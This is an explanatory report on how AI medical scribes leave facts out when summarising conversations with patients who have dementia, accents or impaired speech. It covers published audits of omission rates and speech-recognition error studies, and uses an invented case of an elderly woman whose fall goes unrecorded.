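# Omissions in AI summaries of conversations with vulnerable or atypical speakers

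## How a conversation becomes a summary, and what counts as an omission

An AI scribe records a conversation and drafts a written note of it. Doctors and nurses use scribes to write up consultations, care homes can use them too, and *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes their rapid rollout in social work. The note goes into a file that other professionals read in place of the conversation, sometimes months later, and they are unlikely to learn what it left out. More of what people say may be lost if they have dementia, an unfamiliar accent or impaired speech, or if they say important things indirectly. How much more is largely unknown, because most research on such speakers examines transcripts but not summaries.

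In an invented example, a community nurse visits Margaret, who is 81 and has early dementia, to review her care plan. Margaret's daughter Ruth is there, and a phone on the kitchen table is recording. The nurse asks how the nights have been. Margaret answers that the bathroom floor "came up to meet me", stops for several seconds, then says, "I sat with the towels until it got light." Ruth interrupts to say that her mother is eating well and sleeping much better since the new tablets. The nurse asks about the tablets, and nobody mentions the bathroom again.

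The scribe's summary reads: "Sleeping better since starting new medication. Appetite good. Daughter present and supportive. Continue current medication, review in three months." Each line has some basis in the visit, but the summary leaves out that Margaret fell in the night, soon after starting tablets that may make her unsteady, and spent hours on the floor. The next nurse to open the file will not know about the fall. Real scribes make similar omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) lists patients' reported symptoms and social circumstances among the content that scribes dropped most often.

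### From sound to signed record

Products differ in detail but follow the same broad steps. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that each step works only from the previous step's output, not from the encounter itself, so information lost early can stay missing from the final summary.

During audio capture, a microphone turns the sound in the room into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and converts to numbers. The recording contains only sound, so if Margaret rubbed her hip while she talked, it won't show that. A human scribe might have noticed. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about body language and visible distress. Some products also clean the audio. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, from NHS England, which leads the health service in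 England, suggests that buyers ask whether a product removes interruptions or extended silences. The answer could matter for someone who pauses as long as Margaret does.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts the digital signal into text. Several sequences of words may fit the same stretch of sound, especially when speech is fast, accented or overlapping, and the software chooses one that fits both the sound and the patterns in its training data. An uncommon phrase, such as one about the floor coming up to meet someone, may therefore be transcribed wrongly. Where Ruth's voice covers Margaret's, the transcript may contain Ruth's sentence and only a few scraps of her mother's. In *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that systems also frequently missed or misread sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh",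 which can be a patient's entire answer.

The software must also work out who spoke. It groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each voice in the transcript with a role, such as clinician, patient or relative. Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for its own clinics, identifies both speaker and language word by word, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026). Labelling the wrong speaker can change the meaning even when every word is kept. Kuhn gives the example of a clinician's question that becomes a patient's statement. If the software credits Ruth's remark about sleep to Margaret, the note will show the patient herself reporting good nights, and a later reader will have even less reason to ask.

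The summariser, a large language model, receives the labelled transcript, instructions about format and sometimes extra material from the health record. It writes a draft piece by piece, predicting likely continuations of the text so far. O'Kane and colleagues note that this step, unlike transcription, requires judgement about what the record can safely leave out. Part of that judgement may be built into a template. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) distinguishes "open" methods, which take what is important from the source, from "closed" ones, which look only for kinds of content specified beforehand. A modern language model can do both at once, but a template with headings for sleep, appetite and medication pushes it towards the closed method. Margaret's remark does not fit easily under any of those headings.

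Finally, a person reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and the signed version becomes the record. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* (2025) describes American children's clinics where clinicians recorded visits on their own phones, then edited the model's note with the health record open. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for checking every note. It allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Once both are deleted, the summary can no longer be compared with its source.

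The mention of Margaret's fall could have been lost at any of these steps, and the finished summary would look the same. The microphone may have been too far away, the ASR may have garbled her sentence, or the summariser may have received every word and left it out as rambling. The nurse in the room may have missed the remark too. This is why testing one step shows so little about how the whole process performs. Kuhn judges the research on component technologies to be much more mature than the research on scribes as complete products, and adds that nobody has yet fully quantified the risks for patients with impaired speech or under-represented accents.

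### When leaving something out is an omission

Every summary leaves something out, so in this report "omission" means only something that the conversation established and the summary's purpose required, but that the summary does not record. Leaving out Ruth's opinion of the weather is not an omission, because the summary's purpose did not require it. If Margaret kept a fall to herself, the conversation never established it, so its absence from the summary is not an omission either, even if the nurse needed to know about it.

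Sparck Jones argued that no general-purpose summary exists, because what a summary should contain depends on its purpose as well as its source. She broke purpose down into who will read the summary, what they will use it for, and the situation in which they will use it. For example, a summary of the visit to Margaret must mention the fall if it is for a care plan, but the fall is irrelevant if the summary is for ordering hearing-aid batteries.

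*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a score for medical summaries. In its worked example, a 49-year-old woman complains of fatigue and dizziness, and the language model GPT-4 summarises what she told her doctor. The summary omits her low haemoglobin, which gets the full penalty of 1, her slightly reduced heart function, which gets 0.5, and a trip to the mountains of Vermont, which gets 0.1. The trip might be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry. Each fact gets an importance score, based on its bearing on a model-generated list of possible diagnoses, and a uniqueness score, which is 1/n when n related facts point to the same underlying problem. The final penalty is the higher of the two. Omitting Margaret's odd sentence about the floor would therefore get a high penalty, because nothing else in the conversation points to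 a fall.

Researchers disagree about what to hold the summary against, and the choice decides whether her fall would count at all.

One option is to define an omission as anything in a dataset's reference summary that the machine's summary lacks, as *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* does (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022). This makes it possible to count omissions at scale, but it misses anything the reference also leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 reference notes from two public collections of medical consultations against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the British collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

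Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, used the clinician's judgment as the standard. Physicians in a Californian health system marked an omission when the draft lacked something they would have included if they had written the note themselves. One draft left out a discussion of home safety and a recommendation about assisted living, an omission the physician rated 3 for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 5. This standard suits the note's purpose because the person judging the note is the person who needs it. But clinicians can't mark the omission of something they didn't take in, so if the nurse missed Margaret's remark, she would report no omission.

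Fox and colleagues instead start from the transcript. They extract a fact sheet, a checked list of the separate facts established in the conversation, and look for each one in the note. They acknowledge that this is stricter than good clinical practice, because a concise note may properly leave out some of those facts. The method would detect that a note omitted Margaret's fall if her words reached the transcript and the person or system that drew up the list understood that a floor that "came up" meant a fall. If speech recognition drops a speaker's words, a fact sheet based on the transcript can miss the same facts as the note. The fact sheet would then have to come from the recording, or from a script that fixed the facts before anyone spoke.

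An omission rate also depends on how strictly errors are judged, so it should be read alongside the standard used. In *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes, the same team (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gave one model the same candidate errors, of all types, with two different review instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

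### How much of the fact survives

A complete omission leaves out the fact entirely, as in Margaret's summary. A partial omission keeps the fact but leaves out something that gave it meaning, such as its severity, date or degree of doubt. A summary that said "had a fall" without mentioning the hours on the floor would be a partial omission.

Researchers' working definitions of an omission tend to include partial losses. Schumacher and colleagues record an omission if "severe" is dropped from "severe pain". *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a missing onset, duration or side of the body, as well as vague wording such as "antibiotic given" when the source names the drug, dose and interval. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues report a real case in which an AI scribe wrote up an ear examination without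 recording which ear.

Lost doubt is the easiest of these to overlook, since the shortened sentence sounds more competent than the original. Fox and colleagues found it in clinicians' own reference notes, where "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. Margaret's words make a fall very likely without quite stating it, so a faithful note would keep that doubt and might read "possible fall in bathroom at night, described indirectly, not yet explored".

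A third situation, harder to classify, is when a fact is missing from the place where a reader would look for it but present elsewhere in the summary. For instance, the history of Margaret's month might contain no fall while the plan at the bottom mentions a grab rail "following fall". Facts are often repeated in clinical notes. Of 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in their corrected notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. In their benchmark of deliberately damaged notes, a removed statement counts as an omission even when a full restatement survives under another heading. In their audit of commercial scribes, however, reviewers rejected many candidate errors because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Under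 the definition above, the audit's practice is the better default, because a summary that restates the fact elsewhere still records it. An omission remains only where the purpose requires the fact in a particular place, such as an allergy field that a prescriber checks without reading the rest.

### Omission and hallucination

A hallucination is something the transcript or summary states that the conversation does not support. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), a study of hospital discharge instructions, measures both omissions and hallucinations against a reference text. In that study, an omission is clinically important information that is in the reference and needed for safe care but missing from the output. A hallucination is clinical information in the output that the reference neither states nor implies.

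Finding an omission takes more steps than checking a suspect sentence. A reader can check a sentence by looking for support in the source. To find an omission, the reader has to list what the conversation established, decide which items the summary's purpose required, and search the summary for each. Fox and colleagues write that an omission "leaves no text to point at". Biro and colleagues reason that a clinician can recognise a wrong statement on the page but must remember a missing one, which becomes harder after several more patients.

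Schumacher and colleagues overstate the difference by calling hallucinations objective and omissions a matter of judgement, since people also disagree about whether a reasonable inference counts as supported. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which relabelling such inferences as supported changed the rate of flagged errors almost fourfold on the same notes. But both sides can at least see a disputed inference in the note.

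The two errors can also occur together. If Margaret's summary had said "no falls reported", it would have contained an invented denial as well as an omission, and anyone with the recording could have checked that line. The summary she got has no such line to check, which in one respect makes it worse for her and safer for the scribe's reputation.

### Atypical and vulnerable speakers

An atypical speaker is a person whose speech or way of conversing differs from most of what the system learned from. A regional accent may therefore be atypical for one product and ordinary for another. NHS England warns of varying success with some accents and dialects, with people who speak English as a second language, and with speech disorders or impairments. O'Kane and colleagues add people with dementia to the groups for whom accuracy appears lower, though they are describing transcription, not finished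 notes. People who speak clearly but indirectly are also atypical speakers, because the difficulty is then in summarising what they said.

A speaker is vulnerable if a gap in the record would harm them more than other people, or if they are less able to notice and correct it. In Britain, people have a right to have incomplete data about them corrected, as NHS England reminds its staff. To use that right, a person has to read the note, remember what they said and be believed. A request for copies of the data halts deletion of the recording if it arrives in time.

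Some speakers are both atypical and vulnerable because one condition can cause both problems. Dementia may make Margaret's account of the fall harder to transcribe and interpret, and it may also make her forget giving it. But an engineer with a heavy stammer who reads her notes the same evening and writes to the surgery about mistakes is atypical without being especially vulnerable. A fluent teenager in foster care is vulnerable if his social worker's report will affect where he lives and he may never see it, though the software can process his speech without difficulty. Atypical speech affects how often facts go missing, and vulnerability affects how much harm each omission does. Even if a scribe omitted the same share of facts for every speaker, the omissions could harm Margaret far more than they would harm the engineer, who would write to the surgery if her notes left out a fall.

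## How often AI summaries leave things out

In most published audits of AI scribes, omission is the most common error. Reported rates range from about 3% to more than 80%, largely because researchers used different denominators and standards. Hardly any of the speech in these audits came from vulnerable or atypical speakers.

### Staged consultations

Most audits use staged consultations, because the researchers then know exactly what the patient said. Biro and colleagues used recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A senior physician edited the transcripts for clarity, then a researcher read the patient's lines aloud and a medical resident read the doctor's for a commercial AI scribe to summarize. Two products produced 22 draft notes each. The residents checked the drafts and found 127 errors, in 31 of the 44 notes. Both products made about three errors per note, but omissions made up 83%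 of the first product's errors (2.5 per note) and 54% of the second's (1.5 per note). The second product made more errors of other kinds, mainly irrelevant or misplaced text.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* describes a British comparison of seven products. The researchers gave every product the same audio of eight consultations, in which actors played both doctor and patient, and compared the summaries with a transcript that a person had checked. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, with a median of between one and six per consultation, depending on the product. Each product's summaries were about the same length whether the consultation took about five minutes or eleven. Summaries might therefore omit more of a patient's story when the patient needs longer to tell it, though the researchers found no significant link between a summary's length and its number of errors.

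Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five digital scribes and checked each note against a list of that visit's key elements. On average, 26.3% of the elements were missing or wrong, and omissions accounted for 76.3% of the errors. All five scribes got 35.8% of the elements right and all five failed on only 4.3%, so whether a given element was recorded correctly depended heavily on which scribe was used.

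*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) recorded deleted words or omissions for all six products it compared, yet rated each product's notes good or excellent.

### Written transcripts and real visits

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested only the summarising step, using written transcripts instead of audio. In each of 18 experiments, which mostly varied the instructions, GPT-4 summarised 25 transcripts of mock consultations with general practitioners (GPs). Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers marked 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations and 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omitted.

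Those averages cover notes with very different numbers of omissions. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut the major omissions in 25 notes from 61 to none. Making the model list the facts before writing increased major omissions to 47, from 24 under an earlier set of instructions. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from transcripts, and the clinicians omitted less than the model but hallucinated slightly more. Most of the other audits don't include human-written notes, so they can't show whether an AI scribe leaves out more than the person it replaces.

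Taylor and colleagues studied real visits with 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an AI scribe. Over two months in 2024, the physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They reported an omission in 18% of the rated notes and a hallucination in 11.5%. They typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, without a transcript, and took a median of 38 seconds to enter their answers. Because they relied on memory, the true omission rate is probably higher than 18%.

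Most of the omissions in these studies were minor. In the British comparison, four doctors rated every error for severity, and 5.3% of omissions scored at least 4 out of 5, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. But there were so many omissions that they still made up 60% of the severe errors. Similarly, Asgari and colleagues counted 286 omissions and 84 hallucinations that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors that Anderson and colleagues found involved omissions. In one case, two of the five scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

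Taylor and colleagues' physicians are the exception, reporting seriously risky omissions in seven notes and seriously risky hallucinations in nine.

### One set of notes, several omission rates

Suppose Margaret's nurse makes ten visits, and the transcripts come to 1,000 sentences. A reviewer finds 20 errors in the ten notes. Eight are hallucinations and 12 are omissions, each the loss of a single sentence. All 12 omissions are in the notes of just three patients, including Margaret. The omission rate could then be any of these:

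- 60%, as a share of errors (12 of 20)
- 30%, as a share of notes (3 of 10)
- 1.2%, as a share of transcript sentences (12 of 1,000)

All three figures are correct, but they respond to different changes. If the vendor fixes every hallucination, omissions rise to 100% of errors even though the notes leave out no more than before. If Margaret's note leaves out five more facts, the share of notes with an omission stays at 30%. If everyone talks longer about the weather, omissions as a share of transcript sentences fall.

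None of these rates measures how likely a fact the care plan needs is to be left out. Measuring that requires a list of the needed facts. If the ten visits established 60 of them and the notes left out 12, the omission rate is 20%. Anderson and colleagues' checklist comes closest to this measure. On average, the best platform omitted 13.3% of key elements, and the worst, a free product that wrote much shorter notes, omitted 34.1%.

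| Audit | Source of the speech or text | Omission figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Researchers and residents reading edited scripts | 54% and 83% | Errors, by product |
| *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* | Actors | 83.8% | Errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | Simulated visits | 76.3% | Errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real patients and physicians | 18% | Notes |
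| Asgari and colleagues | Written transcripts of mock consultations | 3.45% | Transcript sentences |
| Fox and colleagues | Mostly actors and simulated visits | 23.1% | Errors |
| Fox and colleagues | The same | 15.4% | Notes |

The 3.45% omission rate from Asgari and colleagues is a share of everything in the transcripts, including greetings and repetition, so it does not mean that the notes kept more than 96% of what mattered. By the same counts, the notes averaged nearly four omissions each, and omissions made up 90% of all the errors the doctors marked.

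*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) confuses the denominators, presenting the 3.45% as the result of reviewing nearly 13,000 summary sentences. That would make about 450 omissions, but the doctors marked 1,712. The mistake is understandable because the abstract by Asgari and colleagues gives the number of note sentences just before the two rates and never mentions the transcript sentences.

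The share of AI scribes found to leave out details depends on whether one omission is enough to count. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how 20 scribes had performed on two simulated recordings before the province approved them. Seventeen (85%) missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six (30%) did so in both. The auditor's chart of inaccuracies shows only the six, so someone who reads only the chart will underestimate how many scribes had this problem at least once.

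### Why one large audit found relatively few omissions

Fox and colleagues' audit, *One note in three*, is the most recent of these studies and the hardest to reconcile with the others. In the summer of 2026 they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. A language model then searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled any disagreement. The 618 errors that remained appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Omissions made up only 23.1% of these errors and appeared in 15.4% of the notes.

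The reviewing models were instructed to reject a proposed error if they could defend doing so. Under this strict instruction, one model confirmed only 9.3% of a sample of proposed errors. It confirmed 79.0% under a lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of the 115 notes in the sample with a confirmed error was 27.8% under the strict instruction and 96.5% under the lenient one.

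There is no independent way to tell which standard is right, though clinicians may be closer to the lenient one. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, looked at 13 proposed errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine. That is a very small sample, and clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a reviewer shows them.

Strictness explains much of the low error count, but not the low share of omissions. Even under the lenient instruction, omissions made up only 28.2% of confirmed errors, far below the 54% to 84% in the audits of staged consultations. A likelier reason is that only one of the model's eleven targeted searches was for missing facts. Omissions were already just 31.1% of the proposed errors in the re-reviewed sample. People who read a note with the visit fresh in their minds may notice gaps first and never look for misplaced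 text or an invented date.

The set-up also gave the scribes no patient records, so they made up names, sexes and dates. These inventions account for 137 of the 618 errors, and without them, omissions would make up roughly 30% of the total. The search may also have missed some omissions, since Fox and colleagues found in a companion benchmark that language models are much worse at noticing missing content than altered content.

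The gap narrows if omissions are counted per note. Under the lenient instruction, Fox and colleagues' figures give about 2.5 omissions per note, including some duplicates. The two products Biro and colleagues audited averaged 1.5 and 2.5. The scribes in the two audits may have left out similar amounts, even though omissions were a much smaller share of the errors in one audit than in the other.

Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported. Fox and colleagues call the two figures consistent but don't claim that this is validation. That seems right, because a more lenient review would almost certainly have raised their figure well above 18%. The small difference also doesn't show that scribes improved between 2024 and 2026, because nobody ran the same test on both generations of software.

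### Who ran the audits, and who was speaking

Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and their main message, that an error rate means little without the method behind it, suits that business. They did release their prompts and results, and they didn't use Composo's commercial products for the measurements. The GPT-4 study's researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe, and they concluded that their best instructions produced fewer errors than human note-takers make, according to published figures. Biro and colleagues declared no conflicts of interest.

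Scribe vendors have published other evaluations, sometimes with generous definitions. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information but counted only major or critical gaps. Another vendor found errors in 24.4% of its notes with an automated reviewer and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them unaided.

The choice of speakers is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know about Margaret. Biro and colleagues edited their scripts for clarity, which removes much of what could make a patient hard to follow. They acknowledge that real patients and clinicians would vary more in language, tone and volume. One of the eight British scenarios was about memory loss, and the scribes' notes on it scored well, but an actor played the patient. Asgari and colleagues used only written transcripts, as did one of the three products in Fox and colleagues' audit, so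 those scribes could not mishear anyone. Both audits also used mock consultations from the same public collection, so they overlap.

Audits of scribes seldom report results by type of speaker, apart from some tests with accented speech. Taylor and colleagues studied real patients and linked each rating to the patient's characteristics, but they used the link only to describe the sample and did not report whether omissions were more common for some patients than for others. The agencies that chose Ontario's scribes asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias, but not to provide test results. The province's Auditor General warned that accents in particular could lead scribes to misinterpret important health details.

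Limited evidence suggests that harder conversations produce worse notes. In the British comparison, the median number of errors was zero for a headache consultation with a clear diagnosis and five for a rash that the doctor was unsure about. Notes from the rash and sleep apnoea scenarios also did badly when the researchers weighted errors by severity. The researchers suggest that hesitant or ambiguous answers, such as "no, no, no, no, yes", may partly explain this, but they did not test it.

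In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 38% of the 141 who used scribes reported more errors when carers or several patients were in the room, and 35% reported more for patients with complex histories. These figures reflect the GPs' impressions of errors in general, not counts of omissions. Margaret's visit, with Ruth answering for her, is the kind of consultation these GPs described.

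## Words lost in speech recognition: accents, dementia and impaired speech

Research on speech recognition often reports results for atypical speakers, which most audits of AI scribes do not. It compares transcripts with what people said, so it shows how inaccurate the text may be when the summariser receives it. A word missing from the transcript does not always mean a fact missing from the summary, because the surrounding words sometimes supply the meaning.

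### What word error rate counts

Researchers usually score transcripts by word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. If the software turns Margaret's nine words, "I sat with the towels until it got light", into "Um, I sat with a towel till it got light", it has made three substitutions and one insertion, so the WER is 4/9, or 44%. A transcript that reads "I sat with the towels" also has a WER of 44%, because four words are missing. The first transcript keeps everything the nurse needs, but the second omits that Margaret was there until dawn.

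Commercial systems can differ in the same way. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven live systems in October and November 2026 for a company that makes a dictation app. Zoom's system and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly the same WER, 7.4% and 7.3%, on English that one person read aloud in a quiet room. When the same person whispered messages, Zoom's WER was 34.7% and OpenAI's was 8.8%. Zoom's system left out 28% of the whispered words, and OpenAI's left out 1%.

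WER also gives every word the same weight, so getting a drug name wrong would barely affect the score. One Deepgram system transcribed 81% of the words in names correctly, compared with 91% of other words, but names were so rare that this gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to its WER.

### How speech goes missing

Some products use a voice activity detector, a small model that detects whether a stretch of sound contains speech, and remove whatever it classes as silence before the audio reaches the ASR model. The detector can misclassify a weak voice as silence. When Mansoor and colleagues put such a filter in front of Whisper, OpenAI's openly released ASR model, the WER on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

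That test used only 16 whispered messages, so they repeated it with a public collection of recordings in which 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Filtered Whisper had a WER of 1.0% on the normal readings but lost 39% of the whispered words. Six commercial systems lost under 2% of them, so the words were clear enough to transcribe. Sometimes changing a setting is enough to recover most of the missing words. With a less strict detector in front of another open model, Qwen3-ASR, missing words in the original whispered messages fell from 32.2% to 5.7%, and the WER on ordinary speech did not rise. Few patients whisper through an appointment, but illness can weaken a voice, and a phone at the far end of a table picks up any voice more faintly.

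Long pauses cause a different problem, because ASR software often treats a silence as the end of a speaker's turn. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. The default version of Microsoft's service stopped transcribing early when these speakers took long pauses, so the researchers had to use another version. Margaret stops for several seconds before she mentions the towels. If the software stopped transcribing during that silence, the transcript would include her odd remark about the floor but not the sentence that shows how long she was on it.

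A reader may have no way of noticing such a loss. Two AssemblyAI models dropped the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages in the dictation tests, and the text simply ended early. Switching off the rule for ending a turn only reduced the share of whispered words the newer model left out from 25.7% to 22.7%, so that rule was not the main cause. Outsiders cannot see what else happens inside a hosted service, so a buyer can only find out how many words it drops by testing it with the kinds of voices it will transcribe.

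Speech recognition can miss a speaker's words when other people are talking. Mansoor and colleagues also used recordings of audiobook sentences replayed in a room where several people were talking, with a distant microphone. Word error rates were between 38.7% and 94.9%, mostly because of missing words. Recognising speech in a care home lounge may be no easier.

A system's language setting can also cause it to omit speech. The same researchers joined clips in English and another language to make two-language recordings. With only English selected, three of the eleven systems lost the other language in 86–99% of the recordings, compared with 33–46% when both languages were selected. The joins were artificial, and the speaker changed along with the language, so the figures may not match natural conversation. Still, if only English is selected, a patient who switches to her first language to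 describe a pain could have the whole description left out.

### Speech that software tidies away

ASR models also learn to leave out words. Whisper drops many fillers and repetitions, a style that *CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) calls "intended" rather than verbatim transcription. This makes transcripts easier to read, which usually suits someone dictating an email. In a consultation, though, the hesitation may be the only sign that a patient is unsure. A careful nurse might ask different questions after "Um, I, I think so, yes" than after "I think so, yes."

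Speech recognition systems differ in which disfluencies they remove, and some remove them even when set to keep them. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five systems on recordings of 22 learners telling a story, and set or prompted each system to keep disfluencies. The recordings contained 157 fillers, such as "um", and 40 immediate repetitions of a word or two. Whisper's transcripts had 64 fillers. AssemblyAI's had 155 but only 9 of the repetitions, while Rev AI's had 152 fillers and 32 repetitions. In the 54 places where speakers corrected themselves, AssemblyAI got about 61% of the words right and the other four systems got 77–81%. These errors could do more damage than a missing "um", because a self-correction often changes the fact being stated.

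Tidying a transcript can raise or lower its word error rate (WER), depending on the reference text. In the dictation tests, the reader sometimes departed from the script, so the researchers scored each transcript against both the script and what the reader actually said. Google's Gemini has a mode that removes fillers and false starts. Turning it on lowered Gemini's WER on quiet speech from 6.9% to 3.9% against the script, but raised it from 3.7% to 4.6% against the reader's actual words.

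Wagner and colleagues retrained Whisper to write verbatim, and its WER on recorded meetings fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. Some of the improvement may have come from training on other recordings in the same collection, but the drop suggests that many of the original "errors" were words Whisper had left out to produce a cleaner transcript. This makes WER hard to interpret for people who hesitate or repeat themselves a lot, because a high figure may reflect missing symptoms or only dozens of missing "ums". Mei and colleagues therefore recommend scoring transcripts under several cleaning rules and asking the speakers which kind of transcript they want.

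### Dementia

For *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues analysed recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as a request to turn on the bedroom light. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. The researchers ran each command through two versions of Whisper and compared the results with human transcripts.

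The word error rate (WER) averaged about 32% for people with dementia and 12% for those with normal cognition. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants. People with mild impairment had a WER of about 14%, which was not significantly different from the normal group's.

The larger of the two models did better for everyone, especially the people with dementia. If the researchers coded the two models as +1 and −1, as is common, their coefficients imply an adjusted gap of about 22 points with the smaller model and 6 with the larger. The researchers chose models that could run privately on a laptop, and even the larger one has only about half as many parameters as the biggest version of Whisper, so 32% is not a good estimate of a current commercial scribe's WER.

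The gap was widest for commands that control devices and almost disappeared for commands about reminders. This may be partly because many device commands are very short. In "Alexa, pause", one wrong word makes the WER 50%.

WER was higher when speech was quieter, when it had more shimmer (small, rapid variations in loudness that can make a voice sound rough) and when silence took up less of the recording. People with dementia usually pause more, but in this task they paused less, perhaps because they waited less between "Alexa" and the command. The finding therefore doesn't mean that the long silences of ordinary conversation are harmless. For each feature, a typical difference between recordings went with a difference of only one or two points of WER, so the three features probably explain only part of the gap in WER.

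Cohn and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate of the difficulty in real use. People reading a command don't have to search for a word, remember what happened or decide where to begin. The researchers also excluded anything off-task and four people with severe impairment.

A German study allows a more direct comparison, because the same people both read aloud and spoke freely. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, describe recordings of 208 people at nine memory clinics: 83 healthy volunteers, 59 people with mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease and 66 with mild to moderate dementia. They tested three openly available ASR models. The most accurate overall was Whisper's large version, which had these average WERs:

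| Task | Healthy | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a story aloud | 5.0% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| Describing a picture | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| Describing the picture from memory | 8.4% | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| Retelling the story from memory | 10.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| Naming drawings | 10.9% | 20.2% | 23.6% |
| Naming animals for a minute | 13.9% | 21.6% | 18.9% |

With all three models, WER rose from the healthy group to the mildly impaired group and again to the group with dementia. The only exception was animal naming, where two of the models had a slightly higher WER for the mildly impaired group than for the group with dementia. Retelling a story, the task most like giving a medical history, was harder to transcribe than reading. For people with dementia, Whisper's WER was 15.2% for reading and 25.2% for retelling, and that of NVIDIA's Parakeet was 14.0% and 37.4%.

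Whisper also made more errors on the healthy volunteers' free speech than on their reading, so the disparity did not grow by every measure. Between reading and retelling, the gap in WER between the healthy and dementia groups widened from about 10 points to 14, but the ratio fell from three to one to a little over two to one. The number of errors matters more than the ratio to someone whose record depends on the transcript, and Whisper clearly made more errors on free speech.

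The two studies disagree about mild impairment. Cohn and colleagues suggest that reading aloud may have hidden a difference among their participants, but the German volunteers differed even when reading, with word error rates of 5.0% and 8.2%. How each study diagnosed people may matter more. The German clinics confirmed Alzheimer's disease with biological markers, whereas the American study classed people as mildly impaired from a single screening test, so some of them may have been healthy.

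Neither study reports deletions separately, so it's impossible to tell how many words were left out and how many were changed. A fairly high WER may also matter little for some tasks. When Braun and colleagues counted the animals each person named, counts from Whisper's transcripts correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with counts from human transcripts, although Whisper's WER on that task was about 18%. But a correlation shows only that the transcripts ranked people in nearly the same order. If Whisper had dropped one animal in ten from everybody's list, the correlation would still have been perfect, so a high correlation doesn't rule out the loss of an important word, such as "fell", from a patient's transcript.

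Both sets of recordings were also made in easier conditions than a home visit like Margaret's, where she is talking in her kitchen and Ruth is talking over her. The German volunteers spoke into identical tablets in quiet rooms, and the study excluded people with depression, Parkinson's disease or major cerebrovascular disease.

### Accents and dialects

In 2020, a team led by Allison Koenecke found that commercial speech recognition made about twice as many errors for Black American speakers as for white ones. The result made speech recognition a standard example of unfairness in AI, but vendors have since replaced the systems tested. More recent studies of non-native, regional and dialect speakers show much lower error rates for many of them, though the rates are still unequal. These studies don't show whether the gap between Black and white Americans has changed.

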